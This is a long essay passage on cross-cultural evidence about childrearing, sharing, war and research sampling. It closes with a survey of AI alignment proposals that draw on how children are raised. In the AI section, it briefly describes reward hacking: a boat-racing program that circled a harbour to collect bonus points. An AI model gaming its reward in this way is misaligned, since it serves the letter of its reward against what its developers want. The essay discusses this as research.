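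In the ultimatum game, two anonymous players divide a sum usually worth at least a day's wage. The first player offers the second a share. If the second accepts, the first keeps the rest. If the second refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any amount, and a first player who expected that would offer as little as possible. University students rarely play this way. They most often offer half, offer 40–45% on average, and refuse an offer of 20% about half the time.

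The small-scale societies varied far more than the students:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Everyday sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable, because the researcher made up the offers | Whaling crews divide each catch by fixed rules |
| Ache, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | A hunter gives up his share and the other households divide the meat equally |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | A large gift puts the receiver in debt |
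| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat widely, but complain and sometimes hide it |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families share little with outsiders |

The Quichua of Ecuador made the lowest average offer, 25%. People did not usually make the smallest possible offer in any society. Some Au players refused offers of more than half, which makes sense where accepting a big gift means owing the giver.

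Henrich and colleagues found that two conditions predicted a society's average offer. One was how much people gain by working with others outside the close family, as whale hunters do. The other combined how much people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making happens above the household. Together these accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. The measures are rough, because the researchers ranked the societies by standing in a line and changing places until each agreed with his or her neighbours. They also say they can't tell whether the conditions or the generosity came first, since generous people may find it easier to trade and work together.

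The game experiments did not test whether childrearing predicted players' offers, so they can't show whether a society's way of raising children makes its adults generous. A player's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Most of the variation was among people who had grown up in the same society, and their sex, age, wealth and schooling did not consistently explain it.

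It is also uncertain how well an anonymous game measures cooperation. The Hadza feed one another every day, yet in the game they made low offers and refused many of the offers they received. Henrich and colleagues think the Hadza share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism, and note that hunters sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat home. An anonymous game removes that pressure. The same doubt applies to the BaYaka game with sweets.

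When a game resembled a familiar practice, people seemed to follow its rules. Among the Orma, herders in Kenya, families contribute to a *harambee*, a collection for a road or a school, and richer families are expected to give more. The Orma called a game in which players paid into a common pot "the harambee game", and richer players gave more in it. In the ultimatum game, which they did not associate with a harambee, wealth made no difference.

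Players must have learned such rules. American second graders are fairly selfish in these games and become more even-handed until their early twenties. Elsewhere, children's sharing also moves towards local adult habits as they grow. But the Whitings scored helpfulness only up to age 11, so even the best-known evidence on chores doesn't show how generous those children were as adults.

### Gossip, ridicule and the camp

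If the Hadza share because others are watching, adult life may keep people cooperative whatever their childhoods were like. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner, 2005) examines how adults put this kind of pressure on each other. Wiessner took notes on 308 group conversations, about half in 1974 and half in 1996–97. People criticised someone in 56% of them and praised someone in only 7%, and they praised generosity only once. Wiessner explains that sharing is supposed to be routine, and even saying thank you would imply a debt.

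The criticism started with mockery and could become harsher. People teased two men who acted like big shots and, when they didn't stop, criticised them harshly over several days. One left for a few weeks after people refused to share meat with him. The other killed one of his few cows and gave the meat away. Punishing people was also risky for the group, which could lose a useful member or end up in a fight. According to Peaceful Societies, 3% of group punishments ended in violent brawls.

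These percentages describe only group talk, because Wiessner chose times when more than three people were present. She also found that gossip had only a limited effect on behaviour, perhaps because around 30% of it came from competition and jealousy. Still, adults with this much to lose from a bad reputation have reasons to share that don't depend on how their mothers treated them.

Children were always present when groups criticised someone in this way. A Ju/'hoansi girl will have heard what people say about braggarts many times before anyone says it about her. Sanctions among adults are therefore part of how children grow up, so "upbringing" and "institutions" are harder to separate than they look.

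Observing the same people as their circumstances change is more revealing. In 1959 a South African administrator began settling Ju/'hoansi at Tjumlkui, a centre with a store, a school and a clinic. By 1973 as many as 900 people lived there, and by the late 1970s drunkenness and violence were severe enough that some left to stay with relatives for months. Most of the adults had grown up in foraging camps, with the constant holding and mild discipline that Konner described. Such a childhood evidently wasn't enough to keep them peaceful in a crowded settlement with alcohol. Peaceful Societies reports that Wiessner also saw a severe increase in homicides between 1993 and 2003, though some of those adults had grown up after settlement and so had different childhoods.

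*Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues, 2012) tested cooperation among Hadza adults with a game in which they could contribute to a common pot. Contributions differed a good deal between camps but little between people in the same camp. Either generous people had gathered in the same camps or people were adjusting to their neighbours.

In four different years between 2010 and 2016, Kristopher Smith, Coren Apicella and colleagues used games to measure how much Hadza people gave, with 383 participants in 56 camps. In 2018 they reported little sign that a person who gave a lot one year also gave a lot in another. The best predictor of what people gave was the average contribution of the people they were living with at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that childhood fixes how generous a Hadza adult will be.

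I would treat this cautiously. One game a year is a crude measure of a person, and even a stable trait will look unstable if each measurement is noisy. A camp's average may predict better partly because averaging reduces the noise. People may also choose whom they live with. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* notes that the Hadza change camps about six times a year, and cites newer evidence that they prefer to live with people they consider generous.

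Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) found in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* that cooperation varied greatly between Agta camps, too. People reciprocated gifts more reliably in camps whose membership changed less, which makes sense because someone about to leave may never give anything in return.

### War and the training of boys

People who share generously at home may also raid their neighbours. The ethnographies are better evidence on this than the ultimatum games, in which most players divided money with someone from their own community. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004) reviews the Embers' analyses of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. The Embers count any fighting between territorial groups, including villages, as war. Among societies that no outside power had forced to stop fighting, fewer than 10% had little or no war, and more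 than 70% fought every year or almost constantly. Foragers fought only a little less often than others.

In many of these societies adults encourage boys to be aggressive. In *War, Socialization, and Interpersonal Violence*, Ember and Ember (1994) found that, of the childrearing practices they tested, such training in late childhood was by far the strongest predictor of how often people murdered or assaulted one another. They concluded that war usually leads to this training, rather than the reverse. Parents who expect war want brave sons, and boys who learn to attack enemies may later attack neighbours.

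The Embers had two main reasons for thinking that war leads parents to train boys for aggression. First, societies that colonial governments had pacified trained boys for aggression less than societies still free to fight, as expected if parents train boys for war. Second, to check whether gentler peoples had instead been easier to pacify, the Embers compared societies pacified more than ten years before an ethnographer described them with societies pacified more recently. Those pacified earlier trained boys for aggression less.

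The second comparison is weaker than the Embers suggest. They say it "unequivocally" shows that war shapes childrearing rather than the reverse, but peoples who were already gentle might have been pacified sooner, which would produce the same result. Both differences are only just significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and would not reach the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Colonial rule also brought missions and schools along with peace, and these could have changed how parents treated boys. The Embers' explanation is still the more plausible one, because parents have an obvious reason to raise fighters where there is war.

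Some of the Embers' results are consistent with childrearing affecting war. Societies that taught children to mistrust others, for example by telling them not to visit neighbours or warning them about witches, fought more often. Fear of droughts, floods or pests that could destroy the food supply predicted war about twice as strongly as teaching mistrust did. The Embers found no link between war and any of 21 measures of harsh childrearing, although their later work did link physical punishment to frequent war. Harshness in general may therefore matter less than what parents are preparing a child for.

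By Lancy's standard, children have turned out well if they grow into a role their community accepts. A community at war approves of a man who kills its enemies, so he can meet this standard just as a man who never hurts anyone can.

### Parents, playmates and twins

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of psychology textbooks, argued in 1995, and again in her 1998 book *The Nurture Assumption*, that parents have little lasting effect on their children's personalities. She thought children learn how to behave outside the home from other children and keep those habits as adults. Her favourite example was that immigrants' children grow up with the accents of their friends, not their parents. In her view, a culture passes from the parents' group to the children's group, rather than from each parent to each child.

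Much of her case rested on twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people, so researchers can estimate how much genes contribute by comparing how alike the two kinds are. Suppose sociability scores correlate at 0.50 between identical twins raised together and at 0.25 between fraternal twins raised together. Doubling the difference gives 0.50 as the share of the variation due to genes. Genes then account for all of the resemblance between the identical twins, and the home they shared accounts for none of it. The other half of the variation comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors in the test.

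Twin studies often find that the home siblings share has little effect on adult personality, but it does matter for some traits. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin studies and found that the shared environment accounted for about 17% of the variation on average across all kinds of traits. Twin studies assume that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the traits being studied.

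Harris's argument seems to suit hunter-gatherers particularly well, because their children spend so much time together, but twin studies of Americans can't measure how much a camp's playgroup matters. In an American suburb, siblings have different friends, so a twin study would count the friends' influence among the things that make siblings differ. In a small camp, siblings share a playgroup, and anything they all learned there would make them alike, so a twin study would count it as part of the shared environment.

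Twin studies also can't show what causes the differences between cultures. They help explain why people in one population differ from each other, but they can't detect the effect of something that everyone in that population experiences. In a village where everybody speaks Tseltal, a twin study would find no effect of upbringing on children's first language, because it doesn't vary. Yet a Tseltal baby raised in Chicago would speak English. Likewise, if every Ache child grows up watching hunters give their meat away, that experience can't explain why one Ache adult is more generous than another, but it could explain why the Ache offer nearly half in the ultimatum game and the Machiguenga about a quarter.

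The Hadza camps have the same limitation. All the players grew up as Hadza, so the games show that adults adjust to their camp, but not how a Hadza childhood affects sharing compared with a Machiguenga one. Researchers could study this by following children who move from one society to another at different ages. If those who arrive as teenagers keep sharing like the people they left, while those who arrive as infants share like their new neighbours, children must learn something about sharing between those ages.

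## How far the samples support claims about universals

Researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, and the Embers compared 186. Few studies of children cover anywhere near 15, and most cover only one, usually a rich Western society.

### Who gets studied

In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett counted where participants came from in studies published in leading journals from six branches of psychology. Between 2003 and 2007, 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which have about 12% of the world's people. Two years later, Henrich and colleagues introduced the term WEIRD in a review of experiments that researchers had run in more than one population. They found that results often differed substantially between populations, and warned against drawing conclusions about human nature from such a "thin, and rather unusual, slice of humanity".

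Research on children was no better. In *The Persistent Sampling Bias in Developmental Psychology* (2017), Nielsen, Haun and colleagues reviewed 1,582 papers that three leading journals published between 2006 and 2010. About 58% included children from the United States, 18% children from other English-speaking countries and 15% children from the rest of Europe. More papers were about monkeys and apes (23) than included children from Africa (10). The team also compared 2008 with 2015 to see whether the WEIRD paper had changed anything, and found that Western countries accounted for about 92% in both years.

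Recent counts show some change in who is studied. Singh, Basnight-Brown and colleagues, in *Ethical and Epistemic Costs of a Lack of Geographical and Cultural Diversity*, mapped the participants in five developmental journals in 2011 and 2021. The two maps look much alike, with few participants in the regions where most children live, although the number of studies comparing several countries rose by 88%. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, found more variety in the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology* between 2021 and 2023. Of its 116 samples, 63% were Western, 14% Asian and 9% Latin American, and only two samples came from Africa. But they counted every country in a study as a separate sample, so a few large international projects could account for much of the variety. For the same reason, their 63% isn't comparable with the earlier 92%.

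*Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* reports that psychology as a whole has broadened mainly because China now publishes so much of it, and that Africa and Latin America remain severely underrepresented. Direct comparisons between countries are also rare. Carollo, Shermadhi and colleagues, in *Early Development in cross-country perspective*, searched 1,768 documents published in one infancy journal since 2000 and found 58 that included children under three from more than one country.

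Counting samples by country probably makes the research look broader than it is. A sample from Kenya may consist of children at a city preschool, and Singh and colleagues found that papers rarely describe participants' culture beyond stating where the testing took place.

### Two findings that changed when the sample widened

One of the best-known milestones in developmental psychology is understanding that a person can believe something false. In the usual test, a child watches one puppet put a marble in a basket and leave. Another puppet then moves the marble to a box, and the researcher asks where the first puppet will look for it. Three-year-olds tend to say the box, because that is where the marble is. From about four, most children say the basket.

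Researchers repeated this result in so many industrial societies that it looked like a fixed stage of growth. In 2005 Tara Callaghan and colleagues extended it to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, most of whom passed by about five. But when Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble tested a much larger group in Samoa, most children didn't pass until about eight, and some older children still failed. Stengelin suggests that in the societies where children pass early, adults talk a great deal about what people think and feel. That would fit Ochs's Samoan village, where adults seldom tried to work out what a toddler meant.

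It is also possible that Samoan children understand false beliefs earlier but find the question odd. In 2013 Clark Barrett and colleagues recorded how small children in communities in China, Ecuador and Fiji reacted to such scenes without being asked the usual question, and their reactions were much like those of Western children. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating several results of this kind, so it is still unclear when this understanding begins. The Samoan study does undermine the idea that children everywhere can answer the standard question at four.

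The second finding comes from the marshmallow test of self-control, in which an adult leaves a child alone with a treat and promises another if the first is still there when the adult returns. Preschoolers in industrial societies usually struggle to wait. In 2018 Bettina Lamm and colleagues gave a version of the test to four-year-olds from middle-class German families and from Nso farming families in Cameroon. About 70% of the Nso children waited the full ten minutes, compared with about 30% of the Germans.

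The Nso children may have more self-control, since their mothers expect them to be calm from infancy. They may also have been doing what an adult had told them to do, and the test can't separate the two. Wen and colleagues describe another experiment in which Japanese children waited longer than American children for a marshmallow, but the Americans waited longer for a wrapped gift. Japanese families teach children to wait before eating, and American families teach them to wait before opening presents, so a child's score partly reflects which kind of waiting the child has practised.

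A wider sample within one country can also change a finding. The marshmallow test became famous because preschoolers who waited did better as teenagers, but the original children came from a nursery school at Stanford University. In 2018 Tyler Watts and colleagues analysed a larger and more varied group of American children. The link was about half as strong, and it shrank by a further two-thirds or so when they controlled for family background and early ability.

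### How much a number of societies can show

A trait found in every society in a sample may still be missing from societies outside it. If researchers chose the sample at random, they can calculate how common such exceptions could be.

Let *q* be the share of all societies that lack the trait. The chance that a randomly chosen society has it is 1 − *q*, and the chance that *n* independently chosen societies all have it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is large, a sample without a single exception would be a remarkable coincidence. Researchers usually draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for *q* gives the largest share of exceptions that the sample leaves plausible:

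*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Societies in the sample | Share that could still lack the trait | A sample of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Hewlett's films of teaching among the Aka |
| 8 | 31% | The experiment on children who object to rule-breaking |
| 15 | 18% | The ultimatum game in small-scale societies |
| 60 | 4.9% | The smaller standard sample of ethnographies |
| 186 | 1.6% | The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample |

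Even if an experiment finds the same result in all eight societies it tests, up to nearly a third of all societies could still be exceptions. Finding the same result in 186 societies lowers that limit to 1.6%, which is still about 20 of the 1,300 or so cultures that van IJzendoorn mentions.

These figures are the best possible, because they assume that the societies are independent of one another. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of some 350 peoples in 1889, Francis Galton objected that many of them might have got their customs from a common source. Ten related peoples that inherited a custom from the same ancestors are closer to one case than to ten. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample reduces the problem by taking one society from each of many cultural regions, but neighbouring regions have traded, intermarried and converted each other for centuries. The eight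 societies in the rule-breaking experiment may not be fully independent either, since two are in Kenya and the five rural groups all had schools. Nobody knows how many independent cases either sample contains. If the 186 societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample count as only 40, the limit rises from 1.6% to about 7%, and if the eight in the experiment count as five, it rises from 31% to 45%.

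No formula corrects for choosing societies by convenience. Researchers tend to go where there is a road, a permit and a translator, and those who study children often work through a school. If a trait depends on schooling, a hundred societies with schools will all show it, and the calculation will wrongly suggest that fewer than 3% of societies lack it. Stengelin similarly argues that findings from the countries psychologists know best agree partly because these countries all send children to school and encourage them to follow their own wishes.

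Recurrence is more convincing when other evidence points the same way. For children's dislike of getting less than a partner, Amir and McAuliffe suggest checking whether related species share it and whether mathematical models of cooperation predict that evolution would favour it. Even then, the same behaviour can have different origins. Wen and colleagues point out that men in Fiji and Scotland both wear a kind of skirt on formal occasions, which doesn't show that the customs share a meaning or a history. This matters for the stronger grades of universal, which depend on a shared purpose.

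### When the test creates the difference

The calculation also assumes that researchers recognise the trait when it is there. Researchers studying children often get this wrong, usually by concluding that a shared ability is missing.

In one test of inventiveness, a child has to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to retrieve a reward that is out of reach. About half of Western children manage it by seven or eight. Lew-Levy and colleagues gave the task to children aged four to 12 in the Congo, and 2% of the BaYaka and 14% of the Bandongo solved it. Yet the same children made jewellery, decorations and toys when they played with pipe cleaners. Wen and colleagues, who describe the study, conclude that the task was a poor measure of inventiveness for these children. The children's play is good reason not to call them uninventive, but making a bracelet is a different problem from retrieving an object,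 so Western children may still be better at the particular skill the task requires.

Other cases turned on the materials or on the adult in charge:

- Children in rural Zambia did worse than Western children at recognising patterns on paper, and improved when researchers laid out the patterns in beans and stones.
- In a test of whether children recognise themselves in a mirror, a researcher secretly marks the child's face and waits to see whether the child wipes the mark off. Most Kenyan children froze. Local adults explained that the children knew the researcher had put the mark there and didn't want to disobey.
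- In a pilot game in a Fijian village, children kept a lot of sweets for themselves. Straight afterwards they gave them out to other children, relatives and neighbouring households.

In the Fijian case, an observer who left when the game ended would have recorded selfish children.

Standard tests suit the children psychologists designed them for. In a typical experiment, as Stengelin describes it, the child is alone with an unfamiliar adult who is friendly and treats the child almost as an equal. The adult asks questions he already knows the answers to, and uses pictures, small figures, pretend situations or a video. A child from a German daycare centre has met all of this many times. A child who seldom talks one-to-one with adults, and who has learned to respect them, has to make sense of the situation before getting to the task. The false-belief test includes nearly all the features Stengelin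 describes.

This argument can also make a theory too hard to disprove, because a researcher who is sure that an ability is universal can blame the test every time children fail it. The Zambian result is stronger than most because the researchers changed the materials and the children did better. A complete test would also give the beans and stones to Western children, because if they improved too, the gap might remain.

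### What researchers propose to do about it

Wen and colleagues recommend combining experiments with observation and interviews in any of three ways. Researchers can run the experiment first and then observe daily life to see what the result means there. They can use observation to find out why an experiment failed, as in the pipe-cleaner study. Or they can live in the community first and design an experiment around what they see. Wen and colleagues also want researchers to work with local people for longer than one project. In Vanuatu, some of the team needed a week to translate a question about what time people go to sleep.

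Their other main proposal is to diagram the assumed causes before collecting data. For example, if two countries start school at different ages, researchers include that difference in the diagram and consider it when choosing whom to test. Comparing "Western" with "non-Western" children skips this step. According to Association for Psychological Science guidance, such comparisons can mislead because they ignore the variety within each group. The labels also leave unclear which of the many differences between the groups is supposed to matter.

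Stengelin wants researchers who work only at home to describe children in Leipzig, for example, as fully as they would describe children in Namibia, including their schooling, families and experience with the kind of equipment used in the test. Their papers should then say which other children they expect the result to apply to. This takes little effort and would have slowed the spread of the claim about four-year-olds, but it doesn't add new societies to the evidence. In Kroupin, Riede and colleagues (2025), *Charting a middle course*, Nielsen advises people with little time or money to begin with communities near their own university that live differently from the majority, or to join a team that already has a field site.

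The proposals partly conflict, because adapting a test to each community makes it fairer but makes the scores harder to compare as the versions diverge.

### How far to trust an ethnography

If tests mislead because researchers don't know the people they study, living among them for a long time should help. In the same 2025 guide, Chantal Medaets and Ana Gomes explain that ethnographers follow people's own activities instead of setting tasks, and stay until they can anticipate what will happen next. This standard is sensible, but usually only the ethnographer can tell whether she has met it.

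A single observer can badly misjudge a people. In *The Mountain People* (1972), Colin Turnbull reported that Ik parents in Uganda turned their children out to fend for themselves at about three, and he portrayed a people with hardly any kindness left. He had lived with them during a famine. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik later, disputed much of this portrait, and in 2020 Cathryn Townsend and colleagues reported that the Ik were about as generous in a sharing game as people elsewhere. Turnbull may have described the famine years accurately but mistaken what he saw for the Ik's usual way of life.

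Other ethnographers err towards admiration. In 1959 Elizabeth Marshall Thomas called her book about the Bushmen of the Kalahari *The Harmless People*. When Richard Lee later asked !Kung adults about past killings, he collected 22 cases. Observers had missed them because years can pass between killings in a population of several hundred. So a visitor's impression that a people is peaceful doesn't show that treating infants gently makes them peaceful.

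Small samples are a particular problem for reports that adults *never* do something, and the anthropologist's veto relies on such reports. The formula for societies also applies to families. If one family in ten follows some practice, an observer who knows seven families well has a 48% chance of not meeting it (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Fung and Chen studied seven families, and Ochs and Schieffelin also worked closely with only a few in each place. Studies this small can show that a practice exists, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't.

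Readers also introduce bias when they choose examples. The record contains thousands of ethnographies, so a writer looking for a strict society whose children flourish, or a gentle one, will find one. Lancy tends to look for passages in which the ethnographer was shocked, which favours unusual practices over ordinary ones, such as feeding a child and putting her to bed. Coding every society in a fixed sample for the same practice avoids this selection bias.

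Some of the evidence is also old. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample describes each society at a particular date, and it includes the Babylonians and the Romans. Konner's observations of !Kung infants are about 50 years old, yet people still write in the present tense that the !Kung "hold" their babies most of the day. For a claim about what children can do without, accurate old evidence is as good as new. But it is a poor guide to how !Kung children live now, and it is hard to check if nobody else was there at the time. The researchers who filmed Maya families 30 years apart avoided part of this problem.

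## What AI researchers have inferred from human upbringing

Some AI researchers have used the evidence about children to work on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals agree with what people want. Human parents seem to manage something similar, so the researchers ask which parts of an upbringing a machine would need.

### Learning values by watching

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes about "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built but which would learn and form motives roughly as a human brain does. In an essay last revised in January 2026, he cites Lancy on how rarely adults teach children directly. Byrnes thinks that Western readers overrate explicit instruction, and that such an AI might pick up human values mostly by watching people, with a small but probably necessary amount of live interaction.

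Byrnes wants to use video instead of live conversation because it would save time. He guesses that a computer might run a brain-like AI about 1,000 times as fast as a brain, so the AI could get 20 years of experience in a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of conversation with a person, those hours would take about 30 weeks, and developers who skipped them would finish long before those who didn't. Many copies of the AI could shorten the delay by talking to different people at once and pooling what they learned. But developers can speed up a video as much as they like, and can label in advance which characters deserve admiration. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether training on video would work.

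Watching saves time, which is a reason to hope that it is enough, and Lancy provides evidence that it might be. That evidence is disputed even for children, because adults teach more than Lancy allows if brief demonstrations count as teaching. It is also stronger for skills than for values. Byrnes doubts that the teaching Lancy does describe, which mostly manages children's behaviour, has much to do with the kind of adults parents want their children to become. But !Kung and Bandongo adults deliberately teach sharing. A developer who wants to pass on values should give these cases more weight than the case of the Maya girls who learned to weave without lessons.

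### What kindness acts on

Byrnes doesn't think that watching people, or even growing up in a loving family, would be enough by itself for an AI to develop human social feelings. He notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees at home from birth, and that some of those people were badly injured. He thinks developers would first have to work out which innate drives underlie those feelings and build versions of them into the AI.

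Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, made a similar argument in 2008. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a television story he had heard about. The heroes take the control lever from an alien ship that can pass through solid objects and fit it to their own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks kind but firm parenting likewise works on children because they have inherited machinery that responds to it.

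He supported this with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything an always-furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a link from that sense to its hair. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when people treat her kindly needs more inherited machinery than a creature that is kind however it is treated. So he thought it would be easier to program an AI to be kind unconditionally than to program one that becomes kind if its makers raise it well.

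Part of his argument is outdated. He ridiculed the idea that programmers would write out human emotional reactions line by line, but today's language models learn to produce human-like responses that nobody specified, because developers train them to predict text that people have written. His main point still holds, because what a model learns from that text depends on how its developers set up the training.

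The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people more than about itself. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) argues that the AI would first have to learn care as a child does. He proves that if neither a learner's goal nor its information depends on what happens to other people, then relabelling which acts are harmful doesn't change how it learns. This is nearly true by definition, but it does mean that somebody has to supply the concern for others.

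Balogh tested a simulated world in which people become thirsty and the water may be clean or poisoned. He gave a network a fixed definition of harm, trained it to judge whether an act would lead to harm, and blocked the acts it judged harmful. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even when their own tasks earned more reward than helping. In this simple case, preventing harm required no shame or wish for approval. But Balogh had reduced everything relevant to 27 kinds of situation in advance, which nobody could do for ordinary life.

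### The case for nurture

Scott Viteri, an AI researcher, argues that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. By nature he means the hardware and basic design of the system, and by nurture its training data and training procedure. He reasons in three steps:

1. Networks that work well tend to arrive at the same concepts. Image-recognition networks, for example, develop detectors for curves.
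2. Values are built out of concepts, so the pressures that make concepts converge should make values converge too.
3. Any species able to build advanced AI, even octopuses, would first have to learn to cooperate on a huge scale, which looks a lot like moral progress.

Viteri concludes that alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

The second step is doubtful, because a swindler may understand trust as well as an honest person does. Viteri admits that the third has a gap, because a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well, and he leaves the link between cooperation and human values for a later essay. The ethnographic record raises a more realistic problem, since many societies whose members share generously with each other also raid their neighbours. Viteri also expects the pressure towards wisdom to come too late, after AI is powerful enough to kill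 people, which is why he thinks parenting matters.

Byrnes replied by imagining an AI that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It would learn only chess, however loving the family was. He also pointed out that a child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, whereas a system trained only to predict speech will say it when somebody else would probably say it. Viteri agreed that programmers have to build something in, but thought they could limit this to shaping how the AI deals with its surroundings, without spelling out right and wrong.

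Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly because they divide nature from nurture differently. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, while Byrnes counts whatever determines what a system finds rewarding as nature, even though developers normally set this as part of training. If Viteri accepts that developers must choose it well, Byrnes's main point still holds. Byrnes plays down upbringing by relying on twin and adoption research, which can't detect the effect of something everyone in a population shares. He accepts, however, that people from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AI's early training deserves attention.

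### Proposals for raising a model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. First it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then they train it to be helpful and avoid harm. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, think that values added in the second stage are too easy to strip away. They propose rewriting the text itself so that the model learns values and knowledge together from the start:

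| Change | What the model would read |
|---|---|
| One first-person viewpoint | "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", followed by the novel |
| Facts as experience | Somebody reads a biography of a scientist who faked data and reflects on the damage |
| Social interaction | A grandfather tells the "I" that people will be kind to those who are kind |
| Ordered material | Simple definitions of honesty, then historical cases of corruption, then hard dilemmas |
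| Early commitment to values | Text that reflects the chosen values from the first word |

They suggest having existing models do the rewriting, since the amount of text is far too large for people.

Aydin and colleagues say that developers might not need to write down values exactly, because children can become decent without anyone telling them the rules. But the grandfather in their example does tell the child a rule, and the child agrees with him. The ordered material also looks more like a school syllabus than like life in a village, where a three-year-old sees whatever the adults are doing. The model would predict a script in which one speaker is called "I", whereas a child takes part in the conversation. This might still help, but the researchers report no experiment. One test would be to train two models on the same material, rewritten for only one of them, and measure how much further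 training it takes to make each misbehave.

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik recommends learning from carers, including grandparents, older siblings and teachers. She says carers have always faced the alignment problem, since they raise independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject those values. Carers pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a safe place to try something new.

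Parents run into some of the same failures as programmers. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began forcing water on the boy to earn more. Similarly, a program built to win a boat race learned to circle a harbour endlessly, collecting bonus points. Christian explains that this matters less in families because parents use rewards as an occasional tactic within a relationship that has wider aims.

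Gopnik writes that the goals people have passed on have, by and large, served the whole human community so far. This may be too optimistic, since parents who train their boys for war are passing on goals too. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that we should expect no more alignment from a general AI than from well-behaved people and trained animals. That may be realistic, but it is not very reassuring when the system is much more powerful than a person.

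### An agent that infers generosity

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried an approach close to learning by observation. Team member Rajesh Rao told the University of Washington (2025) that they wanted to find out whether an AI could learn values as children do, by observing people in their culture.

American adults, 190 who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino, played an online cooking game. Two cooks in adjoining kitchens each tried to make as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook, a computer program, had to walk much further and kept asking for help. The participant could put an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this left less time for making soup. In the first round, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and white participants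 gave away 0.14.

The team then used inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns points and the system learns how to earn them. The inverse method works out from people's behaviour what seems to earn them points. The researchers described each moment of the game by features, such as whether there were onions in the player's pot or whether the other cook had one. The method gave each feature a value that helped explain a group's play, and an agent then acted on those values.

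Both agents valued onions in their own pots, but the one trained on Latino players put a higher value on the other cook having an onion. It remained more generous in six rearranged kitchens, and it donated more in a new task where an agent with a regular income could keep its money or give some to a poorer agent.

The two groups of people overlapped a great deal. They differed by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant only in the first round. No money depended on the outcome. The donation task is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers told the agent to treat money and onions as the same kind of thing. They also didn't have people play it, so nobody knows whether Latino and white Americans would differ on that task. Oliveira and colleagues cite Maasai men who played an economic game differently when the researcher described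 it in terms of a local custom of giving.

The result also fits Yudkowsky's argument, since the researchers had put the other cook's onion among the features the agent could value. Even with that feature, an agent could infer how generous people are without becoming generous. The agents in the cooking game acted on the values they inferred because the researchers made them do so. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that an algorithm can separate how much people care about others from what else they want, and can then generate behaviour with any chosen level of altruism. A designer could therefore use the same observations to build a generous agent or a selfish one.

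### From children to machines

It is roughly true that Maya and Aka children grow up competent in practical skills with few formal lessons. But a developer can't conclude that an AI could do the same unless the AI also has whatever allows those children to manage without lessons.

Children seem to have many traits that help them learn from others, including a readiness to watch, copy and join in. Christian calls toddlers' ability to work out what someone wants, and their drive to help, "more or less hardwired". That may be too strong, since an 18-month-old has been around people who help her since birth. But even a close relative can learn something different from the same lesson, as the chimpanzees did when they skipped the useless steps that children copied.

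Cross-cultural evidence comes only from human children, so it can show that they don't need a practice, but not that a learner that lacks their dispositions could manage without it. An AI might need far more explicit instruction than an Aka child, and it might need less of something that children need. The Bucharest trial is good evidence that infants need a family, but it isn't evidence that an AI does.

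Byrnes has better grounds than most for drawing on Lancy's work, because he wants to build human-like social drives into AI first. If developers succeeded, the AI would resemble a child in the ways that matter most here. But Byrnes says we could infer how an AI will turn out from how people turn out only if it were like a human in every respect, and he is sure it won't be.

Language models are a harder case because they imitate human writing and may reproduce some human reactions. Researchers can find out which ones only by testing the models. Evidence from childhood is still useful for testing sweeping claims about learning. For example, a BaYaka child who learned a rule about sharing by watching is a counterexample to the claim that no learner could acquire such a rule without hearing it stated. Her example doesn't show that a particular machine would learn the rule the same way.

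### Stated principles and examples

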